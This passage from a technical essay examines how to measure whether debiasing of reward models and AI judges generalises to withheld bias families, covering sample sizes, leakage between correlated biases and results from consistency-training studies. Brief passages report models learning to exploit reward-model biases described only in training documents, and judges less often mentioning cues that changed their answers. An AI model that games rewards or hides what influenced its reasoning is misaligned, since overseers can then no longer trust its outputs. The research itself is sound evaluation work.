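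The bandwagon set did not go through this check, and it looks harder. Claude-3.7-Sonnet was right on 74.0% of the bandwagon set's original pairs, against 94.8% for the gender set. Judges tend to be less certain on hard pairs, so a small influence changes more verdicts, and a fold built from them may show a higher BSR even if the bias is no stronger. Running the check on every family's unedited pairs and keeping only those that pass would make the folds more alike. A second check after editing would show how many pairs the edit had spoiled. People should also look at some of the rejected pairs, because a checker that shares the bias under test will reject the pairs on which the bias is strongest.

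The remaining rule limits differences in length, since a rewrite that adds a citation or a reassuring phrase also adds words. Except in its length set, JudgeBiasBench uses only pairs in which the rejected response is at most 2.0 times as long as the chosen one. This limit comes from Park and colleagues, who grouped test pairs by length ratio and found that the accuracy of one judge, a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, fell when the bad response was more than twice as long as the good one. They edited their own pairs by hand to stay within that limit.

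A threshold from one 2024 judge may not suit a current reward model. It is also loose enough that a 150-word winner can be paired with a 300-word loser in a test meant to measure authority bias. Zhou and colleagues applied the limit when they sampled the pairs, before rewriting them, so some finished pairs may exceed it. A developer can instead measure the finished pairs and report the average length ratio for each fold.

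### How many pairs a fold needs

A fold of 300 pairs gives only 240 useful observations for the BSR if the judge was right on 80% of the pairs before the edit. For a BSR of p on n originally correct verdicts, Zhou and colleagues use the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. If the edit overturns 48 of the 240 correct verdicts, p is 20% and the interval runs from 15.4% to 25.5%. That is precise enough to tell a badly biased judge from a good one.

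A fold of 240 pairs is too small to measure most held-out gains precisely, because each gain is a difference between two BSRs. If the control scores 30% and the debiased model 27%, each on 240 pairs, the gain is 3 points with a margin of about 8 points either way. In the invented five-family example earlier, the held-out gains ran from −1 to 6 points, and a fold of this size couldn't distinguish any of them from zero. A margin of 6 points takes about 540 pairs, and a margin of 3 takes about 2,200. These figures assume the two models' results are independent, but both models are scored on the same pairs, so the true margin is probably somewhat smaller. A developer can estimate it by resampling the pairs.

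Most existing sets are smaller than that. JudgeBiasBench's length set has 291 pairs. The test set by Park and colleagues has 80 examples, with 12 to 17 per type. They double the count by showing each pair in both orders, but this adds no new content. If a judge starts with 12 correct verdicts and loses 3, its BSR is 25%, with a Wilson interval from 9% to 53%. A set of that size is good for finding examples of a bias but far too small for a fold.

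To end up with 540 pairs, a developer would have to rewrite about 930 if they passed the quality check at the same rate as JudgeBiasBench's length set. *RewardExplainer* applied stricter rules when it made training data. It kept a pair only if a second call to GPT-4o found that the chosen response was still better, that the rejected response now showed the bias, and that the chosen one didn't. For RM-Mistral-7B, it started with 500 pairs for each of six candidate biases, and only 775 of those 3,000 pairs, about a quarter, passed these rules and a length filter. At that rate, 540 finished pairs would require roughly 2,100 rewrites.

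Merging related types is an easier way to get a large fold. In JudgeBiasBench, authority, assertiveness and concreteness together have 1,093 pairs, and sycophancy and sentiment together have 692. But merging leaves fewer folds, which makes the average across families less certain. Splitting the families more finely doesn't really avoid this uncertainty, because results on closely related types are not independent.

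### Who chooses the families

A developer who picks the families can unintentionally pick ones that suit the method. Using a published list removes some of that freedom, but the lists come from the same literature. Park and colleagues started from the mistakes of six judges on existing benchmarks, and Zhou and colleagues took much of their list from earlier work on judge bias. Developers also get their ideas for debiasing methods from this literature, so they have usually already read about the families that a fold withholds.

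Automated search offers bias families from outside that literature. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (February 2026) collects responses to prompts on one topic, along with their rewards, and uses a language model to list features that are more common among the high scorers. The request doesn't mention bias, to avoid eliciting familiar answers. Rewriters then add and remove each feature. The search keeps the features that Skywork-Llama-8B favors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 disfavors, generates variations on them, and repeats the process. It ended with 17 candidates from 7 of 20 topics, and 10 of those candidates passed a significance test for both models on new prompts.

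The strangest bias was a preference for three spaces between words in answers about politics. One sampled response happened to contain a typo, so the search tested spelling mistakes and then repeated words, both of which lowered the reward. It then tested extra spaces, which raised the reward. A developer would be unlikely to put this bias on a list, so it makes an excellent withheld family.

*RewardExplainer* (September 2026) trains a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another. An explanation is confirmed if adding the feature it names to the lower-scoring response raises the reward and removing that feature from the higher-scoring response lowers it. To find biases, the method keeps only confirmed explanations from pairs where the reward model's preference differed from the human preference, and GPT-5.5 then merges and filters them. The six biases found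 for RM-Mistral-7B include familiar ones such as padding, as well as repeating the user's details back to them and mentioning related uses that the user didn't ask about.

This search is only partly independent of the existing lists. About a fifth of the explainer's training data came from two datasets of known reward-model failures, and the prompt used to create its first training examples lists length, redundancy, formatting, confidence and validation as possible shortcuts, so it would be unsurprising if the explainer found those. The evolutionary search requires Claude to disfavor the feature, so it can't find a bias that Claude shares with the reward model.

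Search results also need more work before they can serve as families. Some of the ten confirmed features are very narrow, such as when a model answering questions about its own consciousness claims to learn continuously from interactions. Others may not be faults, such as suggesting that a user distressed by a conspiracy theory speak to a mental health professional. Someone has to merge the narrow features, drop the doubtful ones and decide how broad each family should be, which brings back the problem of granularity.

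It helps if that person isn't the method's developer. An outside group could run the search on the bias-agnostic control, build the test pairs and keep them private until the developers have frozen their method. The search has to use that control or a closely related reward model, because biases differ between reward models. The evolutionary search covered only the Skywork family. A developer would learn nothing from a fold built on triple spaces if the control never favoured them.

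## How correlated biases leak between folds

A developer can set aside every test pair for a withheld bias family and still train on that bias, because pairs built for another family may contain it or a prompt may describe it. Leakage is any route by which information about the withheld family reaches the method during development. It usually makes the held-out gain look too large, but it can also make the gain look too small.

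### Features that occur together

Turning a paragraph into a list tends to make it longer, because language models often add an opening line and a label for each bullet. When a developer asks a model to pad an answer, the padding may well include bullets. So a developer who withholds the list pairs and trains on the length pairs probably still has lists in the training data. Suppose only the padded loser contains a list in 700 of the 1,500 length pairs, and only the concise winner does in 100. The judge is then trained on 600 more pairs where the list loses than where it wins, in a fold that is supposed to contain no list data.

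A short script that counts lists among the winners and losers of every development family will find this problem. The test pairs also need checking, because if the list version is nearly always longer, a judge that has only learned to penalise length will do well on them. The developer can split the list pairs into those where the list version is longer and those where both versions have about the same word count. If a 4-point gain is 7 points on the half with longer lists and 1 point on the half with similar word counts, most of it comes from length.

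Length is also linked to sycophancy, though less simply. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They used only posts where Reddit users had blamed the poster, so an answer that sided with the poster was probably sycophantic. One sycophancy label comes from an AI judge, which marked whether each answer endorsed what the poster had done. The other comes from a short verdict that each language model gave in reply to a separate question. The table shows how many characters longer or shorter an answer is when the label is sycophantic.

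| What the statistical model allows for | Answer endorses the poster | Separate verdict clears the poster |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between language models | −73.3 | +9.3 |
| Differences between language models and between posts | −124.5 | −15.0 |
| The same, with both labels included | −128.7 | +16.7 |

On the middle row, an endorsing answer is about 20 words shorter, with a 95% interval of 109 to 140 characters. The verdict has no reliable link to length, and the sign of that link changes from row to row. The two labels agree on only 72.1% of answers. Endorsement is the more relevant label because it describes the text whose length the researchers measured, while the verdict comes from a different query.

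An earlier version of the paper stated that the link between length and sycophancy reverses when human and AI judges disagree. The current abstract and the analysis of these answers don't repeat that claim, and these labels couldn't test it because neither is from a person. Human opinion affects the data only through the choice of posts.

If agreeable answers are shorter, training a reward model to prefer short answers would make it more sycophantic, and the held-out gain on sycophancy would be too low. If the test pairs are made by adding flattery, the gain would be too high, because praise adds words and a reward model that penalises length would score the flattering answers lower. Lamparth and colleagues also cite experiments by Beigi and colleagues (2026), in which a language model trained to exploit either long answers or sycophancy also came to exploit the other more. The direction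 of the leak therefore seems to depend on how the developer builds the pairs, so results for a sycophancy fold should include the average difference in length between its agreeing and disagreeing answers.

### Pairs built in the same way

In Zhou and colleagues' training data, GPT-4o wrote all the biased responses, and every one of them was rejected, whatever the bias. A reward model could learn from this to penalize anything that looks inserted. It would then do well on a withheld bias family built the same way, without having learned to ignore that family's feature.

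Their results on JudgeBiasBench fit this explanation. The table shows how often the two debiased reward models picked the better response.

| Debiased reward model | Original pairs | Pairs with the bias injected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.5% | 80.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.2% | 83.7% |

Adding a misleading feature to the worse response should make the task harder, or leave it unchanged for an unbiased judge. Here it made the task easier, perhaps because the models had learned to treat the feature as a sign of a bad answer. That explanation is inferred from the accuracies, and the quality filter that Zhou and colleagues applied could also explain the result, because it ensures that Gemini-2.5-Pro gets every injected pair right, while it doesn't get every original pair right.

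A published Llama-based reward model, tested but not trained in the study, gives a rough idea of how much the filter explains. It had a BSR of 11.4% and corrected 47% of its original mistakes after injection. If the debiased Qwen model saw the same pairs, its BSR and accuracies imply that about 280 of its correct verdicts became wrong and about 430 of its wrong ones became right, which is 58% of its original mistakes. Had it corrected only 47%, its accuracy would still have risen by about 2 points, because it had more mistakes to correct. That leaves about 3 of the 5 points that the filter doesn't explain. A learned dislike of injected text would explain them, but so might the published model's own remaining biases, which could have kept its 47% low.

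A judge can react to an insertion even without debiasing training. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked a Llama-3.1-8B judge to score answers from 1 to 10, with and without a note about what earlier reviewers had thought. A note that 87% of reviewers found the answer unhelpful lowered the score by 1.56 points on average. A note that 92% found it helpful also lowered the score, by 0.46. If the two messages have equal and opposite effects, the presence of a note lowers the score by about 1 point, and its message raises or lowers it by about 0.55 depending on whether it is favourable. A judge trained on unfavourable notes might mostly learn to disregard notes. It would then improve on any withheld family that also adds a note, such as a sentence about the author's identity.

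The most useful check is to add test pairs in which the better response has the withheld feature. Suppose a judge ranks 76% of the original pairs correctly, and 81% when the worse response has the feature. If it also ranks 81% correctly when the better response has the feature, the editing has probably made the pairs easier in general. If it ranks only 65% of those pairs correctly, the judge is penalising the feature, which an ordinary BSR would have counted as success.

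The developer can also run a sham edit, asking the same language model to paraphrase the worse response without adding any feature. If accuracy rises, the judge has probably learned to recognise the rewriter's style. Using one language model for the training pairs and another for the test pairs, as Zhou and colleagues did, makes this less likely, but using two models doesn't help if the feature is on the loser in both sets. It is better to put the feature on the winner in half the training pairs, so that it doesn't predict which response wins. The made-up majority claims in *Making Bias Non-Predictive* already point to the right answer half the time.

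### Descriptions of the withheld bias

A model can learn about a bias without seeing examples of it. The Reasoning-based Bias Detector (2025) is a separate language model that examines a judge's verdict and reasoning for signs of bias, and its developers give it definitions of all the biases it covers. If every bandwagon example were removed from its training data, it would still have a definition of bandwagon bias.

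Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, found that descriptions alone can have a large effect. They trained a language model on documents about the biases that reward models supposedly have, then trained it to exploit most of those biases. The model also exploited others that it had only read about. Resisting biases may be harder to learn from descriptions than exploiting them, but the result means that a developer can't treat a family of biases as withheld just because the training data contain no examples of it.

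Prompts for writing or filtering training pairs are an easily overlooked source of leakage. An instruction to reject answers that are "padded, flattering or over-formatted" covers three bias families, and the filter applies it to every fold. The developer should search all prompts, grading rubrics and judge instructions for the withheld family, including synonyms such as "verbose" for length. Running the fold with and without the definition of the withheld family shows how many points of the gain come from naming the bias.

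The pretraining data of recent language models almost certainly includes articles about length bias and sycophancy, and nobody can remove what a model learned from them. The bias-agnostic control was pretrained on the same articles, so the held-out gain already excludes any benefit they bring before debiasing starts. But training on four well-known biases might lead a judge to apply what it learned in pretraining about a fifth. The gain would then extend only to biases that have been written about.

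The developer can check for this by testing on biases that researchers described only after the language model's training data were collected. For many current models, the preference for triple spaces between words would qualify. A gain of 5 points on familiar bias families and almost none on recently discovered ones would suggest that the judge is relying on descriptions of biases in its training data. The comparison isn't conclusive, because recently discovered biases may also be harder to correct.

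### Debiasing data in the starting model

Developers usually build a judge from an existing model, which may already have been trained on the withheld family. OffsetBias is a likely source because its data are public. Liu, Zeng and colleagues included OffsetBias pairs in the 80,000 preference pairs they released with *Skywork-Reward* (2024), so a reward model trained on that collection has already had some debiasing. It is hard to say which families this affects because, according to Zhou and colleagues, the OffsetBias training pairs come from generic response errors and don't target specific bias mechanisms.

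Earlier debiasing lowers a judge's BSR, but it doesn't necessarily increase the held-out gain. The following numbers for length are made up.

| Starting model | BSR of the control | BSR with length withheld | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier length data | 30% | 24% | 6 points |
| Some earlier length data | 18% | 16% | 2 points |

A developer who reports only the 16% will seem to have the better method, even though that low figure is mostly due to the starting model. Comparing the 16% with someone else's control at 30% would be more misleading still, because it would make a 2-point gain look like a 14-point gain. The control and the fold's model must start from the same weights.

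Even with a matching control, earlier training can hide a method's effect by leaving less bias to remove. The best starting point is a model with published training data. If the data aren't public, the developer can measure the starting model's BSR on every family before development begins. An unusually low BSR on one family suggests that earlier training may have reduced that bias, though the model may never have had it.

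### Overlap inside the judge

Even with perfectly separate data, correcting one bias may change another because the judge represents the two in similar ways. Unlike the other routes, this one comes from the judge, so cleaning the data won't remove it.

Xu and colleagues looked for such an overlap in their Llama judge. For each bias type, they recorded how adding the biased cue changed the network's activations and summarised the change as a direction. Pushing the activations along this direction lowered the scores of clean answers, and pushing them the opposite way partly restored the scores of biased ones.

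They first tested whether a direction works on new examples of the same type. They divided the examples into five parts, found the direction on four of them, chose the layer and strength on a separate set, and tested on the fifth. The table shows how much of the gap between biased and unbiased scores the correction closed. "Refinement" is a remark about how carefully someone revised the answer.

| Bias type | Examples used to find the direction | New examples of the same type |
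|---|---|---|
| Authority | 62% | 54% |
| Bandwagon | 61% | 51% |
| Refinement | 52% | 45% |

The correction kept 84 to 87% of its effect in ordinary five-fold cross-validation. Every fold contains the same bias type as the test, so these results are in-family. They also cover only answers whose score the bias had lowered by at least 2 points. The paper labels the right-hand column "held-out", so a developer could easily mistake 87% for the retention in a leave-one-bias-out study.

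In a second experiment, which is more directly relevant to leakage, Xu and colleagues replaced the direction for one bias type with the direction for another and repeated the push at the same layer and strength. The table shows how many points the scores moved on the ten-point scale. "Diversity" refers to remarks about the author's social group.

| Bias type | Random direction | Other types' directions (average) | Its own direction | Other types' effect as a share of its own, after subtracting random |
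|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwagon | 0.31 | 1.38 | 3.43 | 34% |
| Diversity | 0.28 | 1.04 | 2.65 | 32% |
| Authority | 0.21 | 0.71 | 1.62 | 35% |
| Refinement | 0.18 | 0.51 | 1.13 | 35% |

Another bias type's direction therefore has about a third of the effect of the matching one. The ratio for authority is the least reliable, because its own-direction figure comes from a different layer and a different estimation method. Xu and colleagues conclude that the bias types share part of a small subspace, but each also has its own direction.

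A third is a substantial overlap, but it has at least two other possible explanations. All four cues in the table make the judge give lower scores, so the shared part could be a general push towards a low score. The experiment shows that the directions contain more than this push, since swapping them would otherwise make no difference, but the push could still account for the entire shared third. Three of the four cues are also remarks attached to an unchanged answer, so the overlap may reflect how the researchers built the examples.

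The swap also tested only whether the wrong direction can create a bias. It didn't test whether subtracting the bandwagon direction would reduce authority bias, which is what matters for a fold. The averages don't show which pairs of types are close, so a developer who wanted to group families this way would need to test every direction on every type. Comparing several directions per type would be best, because the top one accounts for 39 to 47% of the variation in how the activations move, while the top five together account for 83 to 89%.

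### Withholding neighbours together

The simplest way to handle related families is to leave them out together. In the earlier invented example, the model tested on length had trained on lists, and vice versa. The developer could instead train one model without either family and test it on both.

| Family | Held-out gain, each family withheld alone | Held-out gain, length and lists withheld together |
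|---|---|---|
| Length | 6 | 2 |
| Lists | 4 | 1 |
| Sycophancy | 1 | 1 |
| Position | −1 | −1 |
| Self-preference | 5 | 5 |
| Mean | 3 | 1.6 |

Retention falls from 20% to 11%. Most of the gain on length had depended on the list data.

Some of that fall could be because the new model trained on three families and the old one on four. Even if both runs use 6,000 pairs, a model trained on fewer kinds of irrelevant feature may be worse at ignoring a new kind. To measure this effect, the developer needs a control that withholds length and an unrelated family, such as position, but keeps lists. If this control gains 5 points on length, 1 point of the fall comes from training on one fewer family. The other 3 points come from losing lists in particular, and only they are evidence that the list data were leaking information about length.

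The unrelated family has to be as large as the list family. If position supplied only 500 pairs and lists supplied 1,500, dropping position would change the training mix much less. The control would then show too small a drop, and the developer would blame leakage for a drop caused by losing a large family. Sycophancy would be a poor control because it is also linked to length. It is safer to repeat the control with self-preference and average the results, in case position is unusually helpful or unhelpful. A 3-point difference is hard to detect, since a margin of 3 points either way requires about 2,200 originally correct verdicts by the earlier estimate.

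If people can't agree where one family ends and another begins, it makes more sense to merge them. Length and lists would become a single family with a held-out gain of 1.5, the average of 2 and 1. The mean over the four remaining families would still be 1.6, but its 95% interval would run from −2.3 to 5.6, compared with −1.1 to 4.3 when length and lists count separately. The wider interval represents the uncertainty more accurately because, once the same model produces the results for both length and lists, they are no longer independent evidence.

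Matching takes no extra training runs. The developer gives the list and prose versions in the list pairs the same word count, and makes lists equally common among winners and losers in the length pairs. This removes the link through length but keeps the two families separate. But matching works only for shared features that someone has thought to measure, and it can make the pairs unnatural. Bullet labels use up words, so a list of the same length as a paragraph may have to omit something, which makes the two versions differ in quality. Similarly, Lamparth and colleagues warn that methods that correct several linked features at once may remove useful information that the features share.

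The developer should decide which families are neighbours before seeing any held-out result, for example by setting a limit on how strongly two features may correlate in ordinary responses. The limit can't be very strict, because length is related to lists, sycophancy and how confident an answer sounds, and withholding everything related to length would leave little to train on.

### When transfer is a benefit

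One objection to withholding related biases together is that it understates how well a method will work after release. A developer who releases a judge wants training on lists to reduce length bias too. The new biases that users encounter will often resemble old ones, so a method that also reduces related biases is more useful.

Which gain to use depends on the biases the developer expects, as with the choice between narrow and broad folds. For a new variant of padding, such as answers that repeat the question in different words, the developer should use the gain with only length withheld. That gain of 6 points may be too low, because the finished judge will have trained on both lists and ordinary padding. For a bias unlike anything in the training data, the 2-point gain is the better guide. The same applies to the means of 3 and 1.6 points. If a search on the control turned up ten new biases,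 and five were close relatives of the listed families, a reasonable forecast for the ten together would be a gain of about 2.3 points.

This defence of transfer covers only what the judge has learned about the biases themselves, not gains that come from how the developer built the test. Some of those gains come from traces of a particular rewriting model, which a padded answer in ordinary use won't carry. Others come from a prompt that defines the bias, which nobody can write for a bias that hasn't been described. Gains from either source will disappear once the judge is in use, even if the new bias closely resembles a listed one. Users do benefit from earlier debiasing of the starting model, but they would benefit just as much without the new method.

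## What results on held-out biases have shown

Several studies have trained a language model on one bias, or on a fixed set, and tested it on others. None of those below withholds each bias family in turn, and most concern language models that answer multiple-choice questions. Only one, by Zhou and colleagues, trains reward models. The results give some idea of how far debiasing transfers, but few allow even a rough estimate of retention.

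### Training on a user's suggestion

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test, in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo to resist one bias, a user's suggestion of an answer, and tested it on eight others. They first asked the model each question without a suggestion and saved its reasoning. They then added a sentence in which the user leans towards a randomly chosen option, and trained the model to give the saved reasoning anyway. This method, called bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), doesn't require knowing the correct answers because the model's own unbiased reasoning is the target.

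The outcome measure is the biased reasoning rate. Before training, GPT-3.5 gave a particular wrong answer 35.5% of the time when the user suggested it and 12.5% of the time when nobody did, so the rate was 23%. For the "Are you sure?" and position biases, the rate is how often the model changes its answer. A control model had the same amount of fine-tuning on prompts without suggestions. None of the test questions came from datasets used in training.

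| Bias | What pushes the model towards a wrong answer | Before | Control | BCT | Gain over control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (trained) | The user leans towards it | 23% | 16% | 3% | 13 |
| "Are you sure?" | The user questions a correct answer | 50% | 39% | 17% | 22 |
| Post hoc | The model has to explain a wrong answer already written for it | 33% | 32% | 25% | 7 |
| Wrong example | An earlier example has the wrong label | 36% | 28% | 10% | 18 |
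| Argument | The prompt contains an argument for it | 67% | 72% | 59% | 13 |
| Black squares | A symbol that marked right answers now marks a wrong one | 52% | 34% | 21% | 13 |
| Hindsight | A bet's outcome makes a bad bet look good, or the reverse | 34% | 33% | 25% | 8 |
| Irrelevant fact | The prompt mentions a trivial fact about it | 14% | 12% | 6% | 6 |
| Position | Two answers swap places | 51% | 48% | 49% | −1 |
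| Held-out average | | 43% | 38% | 27% | 11 |

(One of the paper's appendix tables swaps the labels for the argument and irrelevant-fact biases. The paper's accuracy figures agree with the order given here.)

The paper reports that BCT reduced biased reasoning by 86% on the trained bias and by an average of 37% on the held-out ones. But the control, which was fine-tuned on data without any bias, also reduced the held-out average by 12%, so about a third of the 37% comes from ordinary fine-tuning. Compared with the control, BCT lowered the rate by 81% on the trained bias and 29% on the held-out ones.

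The two gains, 13 and 11 percentage points, are not directly comparable because the suggested-answer bias could fall by only 16 more points, whereas the held-out biases could fall by 38 on average. Comparing retention would be fairer but would require a second model trained on all nine biases, which the researchers didn't build.

Some of the held-out biases are also closely related to the trained one. Chua and colleagues class both "Are you sure?" and the trained bias, suggested answer, as sycophancy, so a stricter test would have held out the two together. Excluding "Are you sure?" lowers the average gain from 10.8 points to 9.1. Also excluding the post hoc and wrong-example biases, which the researchers consider perhaps the most similar to the trained bias, lowers it to 7.8. That is still a real gain, and the remaining biases include some very different from sycophancy, such as a pattern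 of black squares.

The gains vary widely between biases. The 95% interval for the average gain, calculated as in the earlier invented example, runs from about 5 to 17 points, and the prediction interval for one new bias runs from −8 to 29. Both intervals are probably too narrow because all eight gains depend on the same training data. The researchers found no obvious pattern in which biases improved. Two biases they consider similar to the training bias were at opposite ends of the range of improvement, with the wrong-example rate falling by 71% from its starting level and the post hoc rate by 26%.

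Position bias matters most for anyone building an AI judge, because it is the only test in which the model chooses the better of two responses. It is also the only test where BCT did no better than the control. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to ignore biasing text, which position bias doesn't involve.

The researchers also tested how much variety in the training prompts mattered. They had used 64 paraphrases of the suggestion, added a negated version, and inserted the text at different places in the prompt. With only one wording, the average reduction on held-out biases fell from 37% to 20%, compared with 12% for the control. Most of the transfer therefore depended on varied wording within a single family, which takes very little compute to add. The amount of data mattered less. The reduction was still 34% when biased prompts made up only 2% of the 100,000 training examples.

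BCT did not make the model more consistent in general. The researchers asked each question in ten different wordings and measured how much the answers varied. The spread was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits afterwards, for both BCT and the control. BCT also lowered accuracy from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks where the model is supposed to repeat a user's mistake, which suggests that the trained model sometimes ignored the user when it shouldn't have.

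### Later versions of consistency training

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied BCT to newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, and again found less sycophancy. They trained on prompts in which users suggested wrong answers and tested on the same kind of prompt with different questions, so the sycophancy result covers only the bias family used in training.

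Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, came closer to repeating the original test. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B on one of the biases that BCT had struggled with, an argument for a wrong answer. They then measured how often each of six biases switched the models to the wrong answer on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. (They abbreviate this switch rate as BSR, but it is a share of all questions, not of originally correct verdicts.)

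BCT reduced switching on the trained bias in both models. On the five other biases, it lowered average switching for Llama but not for GPT OSS, mainly because it significantly worsened the post hoc bias. The post hoc bias is the only one in the set that spans several turns of conversation.

The researchers compared BCT with their own method, rate matching, which rewards the model for following a bias no more often than it would by chance. For each question they sample 128 answers with the cue and 128 without it. An answer with the cue then gets the reward

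−(p − p₀)(T − p),

where p is the share of answers that follow the cue, p₀ is the share that give the same option when there is no cue, and T is 1 if this particular answer follows the cue and 0 if it doesn't. With p at 40% and p₀ at 5%, an answer that follows the cue gets −0.21 and one that doesn't gets +0.14. Once the two rates match, neither kind of answer gets any reward.

Rate matching reduced the trained bias less than BCT did, but it lowered average held-out bias on both models. For GPT OSS, a developer who compared the two methods only on the trained bias would have chosen BCT, whose improvement didn't transfer to the held-out biases.

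These results are uncertain because accuracy on the questions was below 20%. The models were often close to guessing, so an answer could easily change between two runs for reasons unrelated to the cue. The choice of settings also weakens the claim that the test biases were held out. Imran and colleagues state that their tuning experiments excluded the post hoc bias, which implies that they included other test biases. If so, post hoc was the only strictly held-out family, and BCT made one of the two models worse on it.

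The study also measured how often the models mentioned the cue when it had switched their answers. BCT made both models less likely to mention it, on the trained bias and on average across the held-out biases. Rate matching mostly avoided this decline because its reward ignores the wording of the reasoning. For an AI judge whose explanations people read, a fold could record how often the judge mentions the injected feature as well as how often its verdict changes.

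*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) suggests that such gains may depend on where the cue appears. The study trained two models, with 2 and 8 billion parameters, using four consistency methods and a single cue placed before the answer options. All four methods made the models follow cues less, whether the cue was right or wrong, but mostly when the test cue also came before the options. A model can therefore seem to resist a new bias because the biasing text is in the same position as in training. Like the shared editing style described in the previous section, shared placement can leak information about a withheld bias family into development. The original BCT study varied the placement, which may be one reason its gains generalized so widely.

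### The majority-claim experiment on more models

As the first section described, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on made-up majority claims. Their most striking held-out result, a 39-point gain with irrelevant information, may have been calculated from a miscopied baseline. They also tested the trained model on two other question sets, MedQA and HellaSwag, and repeated the training on two other models. These results help to show whether the 39-point gain could be correct.

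The table gives the gain in accuracy when the cue opposes the right answer, minus the gain on the same questions without a cue, in percentage points.

| Model and questions | Majority claim (trained) | Expert claim | Irrelevant information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, new subjects | 5.8 | −4.9 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, MedQA | 3.5 | 7.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, HellaSwag | −1.5 | 11.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.9 | 15.0 | 11.1 |
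| Qwen3-8B | 1.9 | −1.2 | 2.9 |

The large gain with irrelevant information doesn't recur for the same model on either of the other question sets, where training helped slightly less with the distraction than without it. The first figure in that column is therefore probably wrong, or at least specific to its question set. The expert-claim column is more encouraging. Three of its five tests show gains of 7 points or more, but the other two show losses.

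Placement doesn't explain the pattern either. The majority claim and the irrelevant information both came after the answer options, while the expert claim was part of the text. If placement were the main factor, results for irrelevant information should have improved more than results for expert claims. They did in only two of the five tests, and one of those two is the doubtful 31.7 result.

The researchers also compared their method with two older methods for handling new domains, invariant risk minimization (used in the earlier image experiments) and GroupDRO, which focuses training on the group of examples where the model performs worst. They trained both on prompts with and without the majority claim.

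| Method | Majority claim (trained) | Expert claim | Irrelevant information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 83.3% | 75.6% | 85.0% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 80.3% | 78.3% | 84.7% |
| GroupDRO | 78.6% | 75.9% | 84.6% |

On the trained bias, the new method leads by 3 to 5 points. On the two held-out biases it averages 80.3%, the same as GroupDRO and about a point behind invariant risk minimization. The test has only 432 questions, so even the 5-point lead is barely larger than the sampling error. Still, a paper that reported only the trained bias would show an advantage for the new method that doesn't appear on the held-out biases.

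Results also depended on how often the cue was right in the training data. A model trained only on wrong claims kept its answer in the face of a wrong claim 84.2% of the time, slightly more than the 80.0% for a model trained on an even mix of right and wrong claims. But when the majority agreed with the truth, it kept its answer only 71.2% of the time, down from 90.4% before any training. The paper reports that this tendency to oppose the cue did more damage on the held-out expert claims. Preference data in which the biased response always loses could teach a judge the same tendency.

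### Training reward models on OffsetBias data

For reward models, the closest result to a held-out one is a baseline in the study by Zhou and colleagues. They trained some judges on the biases in their own benchmark and others on OffsetBias, an earlier collection by Park and colleagues whose pairs don't follow the benchmark's list of bias types. The table gives BSR after training on ordinary preferences only, with OffsetBias added, and with data on the tested types added.

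| Judge | Ordinary data | With OffsetBias | With data on the tested types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B reward model | 33.3% | 29.6% | 14.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B reward model | 31.2% | 27.7% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B AI judge | 20.7% | 20.5% | 10.8% |

The first row is the fairest comparison because all three versions use the same hinge loss. OffsetBias lowered BSR by 3.7 points and the matching data lowered it by 18.9, which would put retention at about 20%. Retention in the Llama row is 16%, although that row's last figure comes from the contrastive loss, which probably accounts for a few points of the difference. OffsetBias's reductions of 3.7 and 3.5 points each have a margin of about 2.7, so it seems to help a little.

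This comparison is far from a clean leave-one-bias-out fold. OffsetBias overlaps with the tested bias types, for example on citations, which would make the held-out gain look too large. But Zhou and colleagues built their own training pairs much like their test pairs, an advantage OffsetBias lacks. That probably inflates the in-family gain, which would make the held-out gain look too small by comparison.

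The OffsetBias data may also have had less effect in this experiment than in earlier use. When Park and colleagues added them to the reward model FsfairX, its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 85.8% to 89.8%, and from 65.1% to 80.7% on the benchmark's difficult chat questions. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the Qwen reward model's RewardBench score fell slightly, from 89.9% to 89.3%. The held-out gain could be small partly because the model learned little from the data in this training run.

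Even the in-family results for OffsetBias are mixed. On their own bias tests, Park and colleagues found that the reward model's average score improved but its scores fell in several categories, including familiar knowledge. So when Zhang and colleagues found that an OffsetBias reward model preferred lists more strongly than its parent did, this was not the only case of OffsetBias data helping on average while making one bias worse.

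The AI judge in the last row shows how much the bias-agnostic control matters. OffsetBias appears to lower BSR by 6.4 points from the untrained judge's 26.9%, but the reduction is only 0.2 points, with a margin of about 2, when compared with the control, a judge trained on ordinary preferences. That comparison isn't quite fair to OffsetBias, because its judge learned only by imitating examples, while the control also went through reinforcement learning. When Zhou and colleagues stopped their own pipeline after a short imitation stage, BSR was 26.4%. The gain from OffsetBias is therefore somewhere between nothing and 6 points, and narrowing that range would require a control trained by imitation on the same amount of ordinary data.

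### A bias detector meets new biases

The Reasoning-based Bias Detector critiques a judge's verdict, and the judge then decides again. Its developers trained it on four biases: verbosity, position, bandwagon and sentiment. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* tested the 8-billion-parameter version on those four and on three new ones. To make the new tests, the researchers had Llama-3.3-70B add made-up citations, confident phrasing or professional formatting to wrong answers and make the right answers plainer or more hesitant. There were 500 examples of each bias.

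The table shows, in percentage points, how much the detector changed the accuracy of three AI judges. For position bias, it instead shows the change in how often the verdict stayed the same when the answers swapped places.

| Bias | In the detector's training | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
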